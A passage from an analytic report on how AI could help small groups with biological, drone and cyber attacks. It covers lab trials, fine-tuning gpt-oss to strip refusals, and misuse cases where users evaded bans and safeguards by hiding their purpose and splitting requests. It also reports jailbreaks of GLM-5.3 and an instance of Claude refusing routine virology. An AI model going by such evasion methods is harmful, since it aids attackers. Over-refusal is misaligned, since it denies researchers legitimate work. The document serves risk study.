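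Biological attackers also face obstacles, though. They can't rehearse an epidemic, and a contagious disease may kill people they care about. Many natural pathogens spread poorly or die quickly outside a laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and years to prepare, but its anthrax releases infected nobody.

### Where an attacker can fail

A biological attack needs several things to go right in turn.

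| Step | Why attackers fail | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Very few people want mass deaths, and some of them give up | Little directly, but an easier weapon may keep more of them trying |
| Knowledge | They misunderstand the science or make a poor plan | A great deal, since explaining and planning are what chatbots do best |
| Materials | They can't afford what they need, or a supplier refuses to sell it | Something, but a chatbot can't supply the materials |
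| Laboratory skill | Experiments fail for reasons that written instructions don't mention | Possibly a lot, if a model can work out what went wrong |
| Release | The pathogen doesn't spread, or the police arrive first | Some planning, but not the physical uncertainty |

An attacker must complete every step, so help with one step has a limited effect if another is very hard. Suppose a determined beginner has a 50% chance of getting the knowledge, a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20% chance of a successful release. The overall chance of success is 0.25%. An AI model that supplies all the knowledge raises it only to 0.5%. If the model also makes laboratory success 1.4 times as likely, the overall chance rises to 0.7%, nearly three times the original. That is still small for one person, but it would matter if thousands of people tried.

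### A laboratory trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of whether AI gives beginners laboratory skill, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no experience of laboratory biology, mostly undergraduates, and randomly chose who could use AI. Everyone could use search engines and YouTube, and the AI group could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

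In an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference.

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

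In April 2025, Time's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virtually every model tested outperformed PhD virologists on written questions about failed experiments. Beginners got much less out of similar models, which often suggested the wrong DNA or chemicals. A beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

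The trial is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, and the researchers calculated that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling in the odds of success. The trial also didn't test two of the attacker's hardest jobs, equipping a laboratory and obtaining the materials, because it provided both.

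The models were also old by late 2026. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to exist. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. No one has published a similar trial with trained biologists, who can ask better questions and spot more mistakes. Anthropic has tested PhD biologists, but only on written plans for a biological catastrophe. Those using Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

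### Known weapons and new ones

AI companies have their own thresholds for biological danger. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The distinction matters for defence because governments already have vaccines or drugs for some known threats, such as smallpox and anthrax, but might have none for a new pathogen.

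In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It put Claude Opus 5 in the same category in July and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty".

A company that profits from a model has an interest in finding it safe enough to sell, so outside checks are valuable. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the September judgement and noted that it relied heavily on tests that need many human participants. Such tests are slow, and Anthropic released several new models in 2026. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May.

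Specialised biology models are a concern as well as general chatbots. Forkast reports that scientists can now use AI to compose the genomes of viruses, and that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has open weights. In the first published demonstration, in 2025, the viruses infected bacteria, not people, and a laboratory had to make and test them to find out which designs worked. An attacker designing a human virus would have the same problem and no safe way to test it on people.

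### OpenAI's attempt to make an open model dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how much harm someone could do with them. They retrained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to become better at biology (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing.

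The retrained model almost never refused. But it scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about level with o3 on tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which is similar to CB-1. The retrained model was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

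Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing open models. They retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, so the comparison probably overstated even that small addition. But the existing open models were therefore also more dangerous than their scores indicated.

OpenAI had also cut some of the biology material in the model's training data by about half, but the model scored no lower on biology than a similar model without that cut. Bengio and colleagues regard filtering training data as the most durable safeguard for open models, although halving some of the data is evidently not enough.

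OpenAI's result supports releasing one model in August 2025, but open models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI had also already begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. If open models continue to trail closed ones by less than a year, anyone who can retrain an open model may already be able to produce one with that level of capability and no working refusals.

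### Five cases involving trained scientists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the first detailed public account of how people use a leading model for risky biology. It describes five cases from the company's records, without naming the researchers or their countries.

| Research | What Claude did | Whether the safeguards stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus, including changes that could help it spread | Edited research documents | They blocked the original grant application, but the users later regained access |
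| Bird flu and how it adapts to mammals | Helped to plan experiments and analyse data | They confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | No; the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A catalogue of venom toxins, for painkillers and other drugs | Helped to build the catalogue and a tool for designing new molecules | Mostly not |
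| The redesign of several toxins | Helped with the design and with deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly not |

All the users had hidden their locations because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries. The company banned the accounts but says it is not claiming that these "working scientists" intended harm. It also checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

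Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many of the experiments, if not all, were basic biology. He objected, according to the Greek news site Dnews, that researchers often study the effects of mutations that already exist in nature, which can help them understand how a virus spreads and how to treat it. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity expert at George Mason University, added that a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable has an obvious innocent reason to disguise their connection. Armies also fund research on infectious diseases to protect their soldiers.

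The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, was much more alarmed. He sees no useful purpose in the chikungunya work and thinks AI companies should ban anyone who won't identify themselves. He was calmer about the case involving the smallpox family of viruses, because scientists have published research on such genes for decades.

The two virologists disagree mainly about whether this kind of research is worth doing, as they did before AI. Since experts disagree on this, a filter can't settle it by reading a request. Andersen has found that Claude may refuse even to compare the genomes of two Ebola strains, a routine task for a virologist.

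The cases provide little evidence about small groups of amateurs, because these users already had training, colleagues and laboratories. Anthropic thought the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic, warns that people may overestimate what today's models can do for a biological attacker.

They are better evidence about access controls. The chikungunya users reached Claude through a platform serving dozens of researchers. Anthropic banned the platform in May, but its operator regained access within days. The operator also used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. A ban by one company therefore did little to hinder these users.

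Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological skills is through programmes for vetted users. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wants the same restriction, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London want governments to help decide who gets access.

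### Screening DNA orders

An attacker who learns from AI may still need to buy DNA. Many laboratories order it from companies that make DNA to match a sequence the customer sends. A careful company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. The screening software is cheap to run, and most of the cost of screening comes from paying experts to examine suspicious orders.

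AI can weaken the screening of DNA orders by designing a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 dangerous proteins, and found that screening programs missed many of them. The team warned the screening companies before publishing, and the companies' updated programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

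The study shows defenders getting a head start and using it well. A small group of companies could install the update quickly, unlike the thousands of organisations that have to patch ordinary software. But the team tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. The designs were also variants of known proteins, and a screening program is much less able to detect a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in its database.

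The more immediate weakness is that some sellers screen poorly or not at all. Members of the main industry group for screening say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes, but an attacker can look for a seller among the other 20%. When researchers at MIT tested 38 suppliers in 2023, 36 shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could eventually let some buyers avoid suppliers.

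In the United States, a 2024 policy required scientists with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. In September 2026, the physician Céline Gounder still described gaps in DNA screening (*Anthropic report*). A law requiring every seller to screen would do far more to stop a determined attacker than better software at companies that already screen.

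### Why general defences matter most

A smallpox vaccine protects people from smallpox and its close relatives. If AI helps attackers design new pathogens and they release three new viruses at once, defenders who rely on vaccines would need to develop three new ones. An air filter would catch all three viruses, because it traps particles whatever genes they carry.

General defences also matter for long-term stability, which requires the yearly hazard to keep falling. Vaccines for individual diseases leave the world exposed to each new pathogen for months. Cleaning the air in buildings could reduce the danger from any airborne pathogen, including those nobody has designed yet.

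Epidemics can also turn on modest improvements. Suppose each infected person infects three others, as in the first row of this table.

| Measures in place | New infections per case | Cases in the tenth round of infection, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | About 59,000 |
| Clean air that halves transmission | 1.5 | About 58 |
| The same clean air, plus masks that cut the remaining transmission by 40% | 0.9 | Fewer than 1 |

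Neither measure is close to perfect, but together they shrink the outbreak. Defenders therefore don't have to block every infection, unlike in cybersecurity, where one missed flaw can be enough to let a hacker in.

Building owners can clean indoor air by filtering it, exposing it to ultraviolet light or bringing in more air from outside. Some hospitals have used ultraviolet lamps against tuberculosis for decades. A newer kind of ultraviolet light, called far-UVC, may be safe to shine directly into occupied rooms, though researchers are still studying its long-term effects. In 2023, the American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but building owners don't have to follow it unless a local code requires it.

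The equipment costs little compared with a pandemic. Two $200 air purifiers in each of 3 million classrooms would cost $1.2 billion, plus filters and electricity. The purifiers would also reduce colds and flu, even if no attack came. The difficulty is that each school pays for its own purifiers, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere whom its pupils would have infected.

Masks are quicker to deploy from a stockpile. When COVID-19 reached the United States, the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Reusable respirators last much longer than disposable ones, and buying them for 20 million essential workers at $40 each would cost $800 million. If those workers stay healthy, they can keep supplying food, water and power while everyone else stays at home.

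Clean air and masks don't protect against diseases that spread through food or insect bites. Mosquitoes carry chikungunya, for example, so defenders would have to control the mosquitoes. An attack on crops would require other defences. But airborne diseases are the most likely to spread too fast for other measures to contain.

### Noticing an outbreak early

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for, whereas a laboratory test for influenza finds only influenza. Monitoring stations can use it on sewage or on wastewater from aircraft. AI can help pick out a suspicious sequence from millions of harmless ones.

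If infections double every week, noticing an outbreak four weeks earlier means responding to a sixteenth as many cases. Early detection matters most for a virus that spreads for a long time before it makes people ill, because doctors would notice it late. Testing sewage could reveal such a virus sooner, but sewage contains so much other genetic material that the virus may not show up until a fair number of people have it. A system that first detects a virus when 1% of a city has caught it may be too late to contain the outbreak there but early enough to warn other cities.

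In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began testing volunteers among arriving travellers, and in 2022 it began testing aircraft wastewater, starting with a pilot at one New York airport. SecureBio has been sequencing American sewage without looking for particular diseases. These programmes are small, and a pathogen released in a country without one could spread widely before it reached a monitored airport. Detection also helps only if officials believe the warning and act on it.

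In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to regulate AI companies and to invest in making society more resilient to biological attacks. Masks and air filters don't require a frontier model, so governments can invest in them even if staged access fails.

### Faster vaccines

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Most of the next 11 months went into testing the vaccine and preparing to manufacture it. AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore save little time. AI could help more by predicting which designs will fail before a company spends months on them, or by improving how factories run. Trials would still have to run long enough for participants to develop immunity and for researchers to see side effects.

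The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccines, wants to cut the wait for a new vaccine to 100 days. It hopes to develop and test vaccines for families of viruses in advance, then adapt one when a new member appears. This approach might protect against a designed pathogen from a known family, but it might not work against an entirely new kind.

Even in 100 days, an unchecked outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week would infect about 2 million people. If clean air, masks and other measures stretched the doubling time to four weeks, the total would be about 1,200. Faster vaccines and general defences are therefore much more valuable in combination than separately.

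Making vaccines quickly is also expensive. The American programme that paid for COVID-19 vaccines spent more than $10 billion, partly on factories for vaccines that had not yet been shown to work. Governments also have to keep such factories staffed and ready between emergencies, when there is little for them to make. But in August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna makes.

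Delivering vaccines takes even longer. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A group using AI to build a weapon could attack before those countries caught up.

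## Drones and other conventional weapons in the hands of small groups

Small groups have rarely used biological weapons, so much of the evidence about biology comes from laboratory trials, but there is field evidence on drones. *Cárteles, insurgentes y terroristas* (Europa Press, 2025) reports a count by ACLED, an independent organisation that tracks armed conflicts. In the five years to December 2025, 469 non-state groups attacked with drones at least once, 58 of them for the first time in the final year.

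States still carry out most drone strikes. ASIS International's *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates* reports that strikes worldwide rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, with Ukraine and Russia accounting for about 88% of the 2025 total. Governments and armed groups elsewhere carried out the other 5,000 or so. But some armed groups have quickly learned to use drones. JNIM, a West African group linked to al-Qaeda, made fewer than 10 armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026).

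### What AI adds to a small drone

Most of these groups use small commercial drones, which a pilot flies by radio. Some drones drop a grenade and return. Others, called first-person-view (FPV) drones, send live video to the pilot, who flies them into the target. An army can defend itself by jamming the radio link.

AI can keep the drone on course when that happens. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks its image for the rest of the flight. In Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’*, a Ukrainian pilot describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and says he could not have done it without this help. Russia and Ukraine both use such guidance routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that its successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked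 its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

AI can also find a target without a pilot. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six drones without radio links towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Software on one of them probably aimed for the propane tanks, but the drone hit an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators found a consumer minicomputer, which sells from $249, inside two of the drones. A small group could afford that computer, but it would also need working software.

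A third use is coordination. If drones can share what they see and divide up the targets, one person can direct many of them.

There is little public evidence that non-state groups use any of this in the field. United Nations monitors reported in August 2026 that JNIM and two Islamic State branches in West Africa had not used drone swarms or adopted drones controlled through a cable to resist jamming, according to La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (2026). Some use of AI may have gone unreported, because investigators often need the wreckage to tell how a drone found its target.

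Armed groups' use of chatbots is better documented. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* (2026) describes a Cambridge University study based on interviews with dozens of former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. Fighters said that Boko Haram and its offshoot ISWAP had used AI since 2023 for advice on raids, captured weapons and explosives dropped from drones. One said ISWAP had learned from AI to send smaller, better-coordinated units after forces of 200 suffered heavy losses. ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, but nobody has shown how much of the increase came from AI.

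### Whether a chatbot can write the guidance software

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could write software to guide a simulated drone. Each model wrote a program, observed the drone's flight, and had 12 launches to improve the program, or 15 when the task was to drop payloads.

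| Task | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 (open weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, easily visible car | 80% of launches | 15% |
| Hit a vehicle, averaged over nine levels of difficulty | 20% | 1.6% |
| Drop payloads within five metres of a stationary target | Nearly all flights | 83% |

No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys. Kimi K3 also kept relying on false satellite-navigation signals and ended up more than 100 metres from its destination.

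Real cameras, weather and hardware would make some of these tasks harder, but the models worked alone, without internet access or a human partner. Anthropic therefore treats the results as a minimum, and warns that open-weight models are close enough behind that the gap offers little safety. Some military drones already carry ready-made target-tracking modules, so a group that obtained such a module might not need a chatbot to write the tracking software.

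### The cost of stopping a cheap weapon

Armies judge whether they can afford to keep shooting drones down using the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost per interception divided by the attacker's cost per weapon. In 2017, the American general David Perkins said that an ally had fired a Patriot missile, worth about $3 million, at a $200 quadcopter, which is a ratio of about 15,000.

Cheaper interceptors can greatly lower the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's. Ynetnews cites an Israeli research centre's estimate that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, assembles its FPV drones in makeshift workshops for $300 to $400 each. If a defender could stop a $400 drone with one $2,000 interceptor, the ratio would be 5. If half the interceptors missed, the defender would need an average of two per drone, and the ratio would be 10.

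A defender can accept spending more to stop a weapon than the attacker spent on it if the defender is richer or is protecting something valuable. Suppose a $400 drone has a one in ten chance of destroying a $5 million radar. Stopping the drone saves $500,000 on average, so even a $100,000 missile is worth firing.

The ratio leaves out the cost of having defences everywhere an attacker might strike. Colombia's defence ministry detected about 9,000 attempted drone attacks in 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026). At $400 each, the drones would have cost $3.6 million. The national anti-drone shield that the previous government promised would cost about $1.8 billion, or 500 times as much, though it should last several years.

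### How defenders and attackers adapt

Jamming is much cheaper than firing missiles, because stopping one more drone costs almost nothing once an army has the equipment. Colombian forces jammed about 96% of the attempted drone attacks they detected in 2025, leaving about 360 that they did not jam. *Colombia es el país con más ataques con drones en América Latina* (Díaz, 2026) reports a similar number, 333 attacks, for that year.

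Hezbollah has found a way round jamming that doesn't need AI. Its newer drones trail a fibre-optic cable, about as thin as dental floss, that carries the pilot's commands and the video. Long War Journal's *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (2026) explains that jamming doesn't affect them, but soldiers can still shoot them down, and the cable can break. Much of the evidence for their success comes from Hezbollah's own videos, so TWZ's *Hezbollah ramping up FPV drone attacks on IDF in Lebanon* cautions that the full extent of the damage is hard to know.

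Defenders are starting to use AI too. DW describes a start-up's system that uses cameras and AI to detect drones around a vehicle and pass their position to a weapon. The start-up's founder, Neri Zin, said such defences cannot take years to develop.

Governments often take years to build defences against armed groups' drones. Colombian armed groups have been killing people with drones since 2024, but in November 2026 the defence minister said the national anti-drone shield had no proper plan or funding, and that his predecessors had left no signed contract. In Myanmar, rebels at first seemed to be ahead in using armed drones, but Europa Press reports that the army has since learned from them. Haitian gangs began using drones just after the government and its contractors did, so armed groups can learn from the state as well.

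### The weapons cases in Anthropic's records

Besides the five biology cases, Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse described six cases involving conventional weapons. Four of the users appear to have worked in or for a state's defence sector.

| User | What Claude helped with |
|---|---|
| Someone linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | Specifications and a 200-page proposal for a system to stop torpedoes |
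| A Chinese military researcher | Software for jamming radars and choosing air-defence targets, including 12 in Taiwan |
| A Chinese defence-intelligence writer | Research on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers |
| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Buying European goods through other countries to avoid export controls |
| A Russian freelance team | Software for a swarm of attack drones |
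| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and longer-range missiles |

The Russian freelancers are the clearest example of a small actor. They designed a drone swarm that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested their software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report any flights. They claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify, and seem to have had ties to a university.

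The group in Yemen is harder to classify. The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* notes that Anthropic did not say whether its members belonged to the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls most of northern Yemen. The group gave several copies of Claude separate jobs, such as writing code and checking it. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. It also wanted a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, but Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded any working weapon.

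The cases show small teams using AI in place of software engineers they would otherwise have had to recruit. Both groups already had expertise and hardware, so the cases do not show that AI lets a beginner build a missile. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemen group's requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. It had also built a simulation program that runs without Claude and that Anthropic can't switch off.

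### What limits the harm

A small drone carries very little explosive. According to La Región, JNIM mostly drops adapted hand grenades or 60-millimetre mortar shells. These can kill soldiers in the open, but they can't destroy a town.

Drones killed 31 people and injured 456 in Colombia between 2024 and 1 October 2026. Armed groups made 333 drone attacks there in 2025 and 318 in the first nine months of 2026, which works out to about one death for every 21 attacks. At that rate, it would take more than 60,000 attacks to kill as many people as the hijackers did on 11 September 2001. It would take about 25 billion to kill 15% of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. An attacker needs another drone for each new strike, whereas a virus can go on infecting people after a single release.

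This is why drone attacks can happen almost daily without threatening a whole society, which fits Tabarrok's claim that cheaper technology rarely lets small groups bring down countries. The attacks can still badly harm people nearby. One in the Colombian city of Cúcuta injured three people and damaged more than 80 homes, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *¿Qué pasa en Colombia?* (2026). Armed groups also use drones to watch civilians and tighten their control over mining and coca-growing areas.

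The death rate could be much higher if attackers chose crowds instead of soldiers who know how to take cover. A small explosion can also do far more damage if it hits the right target. Three drones struck an important air-traffic radar in Colombia, and the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia were sent towards a petrol station. In February 2026, about 40 Islamic State fighters used drones to scout the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, and destroyed several aircraft in a ground assault.

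But drones do not guarantee success. When ISWAP used them in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces in October 2025, it killed five soldiers and lost 50 of its own fighters, according to ADF Magazine's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026).

Sales controls have limited the harm less than drones' small payloads have. Díaz reports that most drones used by Colombian groups come from China through commercial platforms, with help from smugglers and buyers with clean records. Nigeria strictly controls drone imports, but jihadists attacked a base there with several armed drones in January 2026. Hezbollah turned to fibre-optic drones after the fall of the Assad government disrupted its supplies from Syria, according to C4ISRNET's *Frustrating Israel, fiber optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026). Explosives are easier to control than drones because they have fewer civilian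 uses, but groups at war can often capture or smuggle them.

Attackers also have to get fairly close to their target. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Hezbollah Uses First Person View Drones Againt Israel* cites experts who put Hezbollah's reach into Israel with these drones at 15 kilometres. That distance is enough for a group that controls land beside its target. In a well-policed city, an attacker would have to store explosives, launch the drone and escape without anyone noticing. AI guidance makes escape easier, because the attacker can leave after the launch and sends no radio signal that the police could trace.

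### What swarms and automatic factories would change

A pilot normally flies one FPV drone at a time, so the number of trained pilots limits how many drones a group can use at once. Software that controlled the whole flight would remove that limit. Suppose a jammer stops 96% of radio-controlled drones no matter how many arrive, while a gun or missile battery can stop 50 drones before it runs out of time or ammunition.

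| Drones launched together | Get past the jammer, on average | Get past the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 950 |

A swarm that guided itself could keep flying despite the jammer, so the last column would matter most. Defenders would need weapons that disable many drones at once. Microwave weapons may do this, which helps explain why the Chinese intelligence writer in Anthropic's report was studying them.

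At $400 each, 1,000 drones would cost $400,000, which some criminal groups could afford. But the group would also need people to assemble, store and launch the drones, and half a tonne of explosive if each drone carried half a kilogram. Any supplier or helper might alert the police. A million such drones would need 500 tonnes of explosive, which would be very hard to gather in secret.

Automated production could remove much of this protection. If robots could make drones and explosives from common materials, a small group would need far fewer suppliers and helpers. If the robots could also build more robots, as in Herd's scenario of hidden factories, the number of weapons could grow like an epidemic, and small payloads would no longer limit the total harm. Nobody has built such a factory. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for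 now, even as AI makes the engineering easier.

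## How many months pass before a capability spreads

Drones took years to reach hundreds of armed groups, because somebody had to buy or smuggle each one. An AI model can reach anyone with enough computing power on the day its developer publishes the weights. Staged access and restriction both depend on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in a model with published weights. If the lag is five months, defenders with early access have five months to prepare, and a government that restricts only the closed model gains only those five months.

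To estimate the lag, researchers test an open-weight model, find the closed model with the most similar score, and count the months between the two releases. An open model released in June that performs like a closed one from February has a lag of four months. Defenders can use this lag to estimate when others will have the capabilities of today's best closed model, though closed models may have improved a great deal by then.

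### The British measurements

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

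AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

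AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it used only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Their safeguards barely interfered with the tests. V4-Pro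 occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again.

The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices.

| | Older closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length attack on a simulated network | $85 (Opus 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same | $85 (Opus 4.5) | $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| A short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
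| The same | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

An attacker with a cheap model can afford to keep trying. If the model has a 10% chance of taking over a network on each attempt, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. But more attempts don't help if the model can never get past a particular step, and in a real network each failure might alert someone.

The most important caveat is that nobody could yet say how long open models would take to match those of April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. By July, open models had caught up only with the leading models of February. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found that Mythos and the later GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend. In August it judged that no open-weight model had reached their level.

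### How long it took to match Mythos

Another closed model took only about a month to nearly match Mythos Preview on a hacking test called "The Last Ones". According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed the test in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No model before Mythos had completed it. Because GPT-5.5 is closed, this did not make the capability available to everyone.

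Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and promised to publish its weights before the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that K3 was worse than Mythos Preview, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. On this test, K3 may have been close to Mythos after less than four months.

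K3 was much further behind at building exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never gained full control of its target, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did better. Its weights came out at the end of August, almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests of the model and concludes that models with similar abilities to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos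 Preview in 56. In a private Anthropic test of taking over a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed at all of them.

If these results are right, the lag behind Mythos Preview was about five months. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to need another 6 to 12 months to catch up. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if governments worry about open ones, but the American institute's own estimate for GLM-5.3 was similar, around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

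Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that anyone who removes the refusals still needs an enormous amount of computing power to run the model at a useful speed. People therefore can't yet run GLM-5.3 at that speed on a home computer, though a small group might rent the machines.

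### Why the tests disagree

Other companies have tested open models since August, with results that seem hard to reconcile.

Irregular, a company that tests AI security, gave GLM-5.3 a set of 13 long attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed 3 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate evaluations. The scenarios differed, so the results are only roughly comparable.

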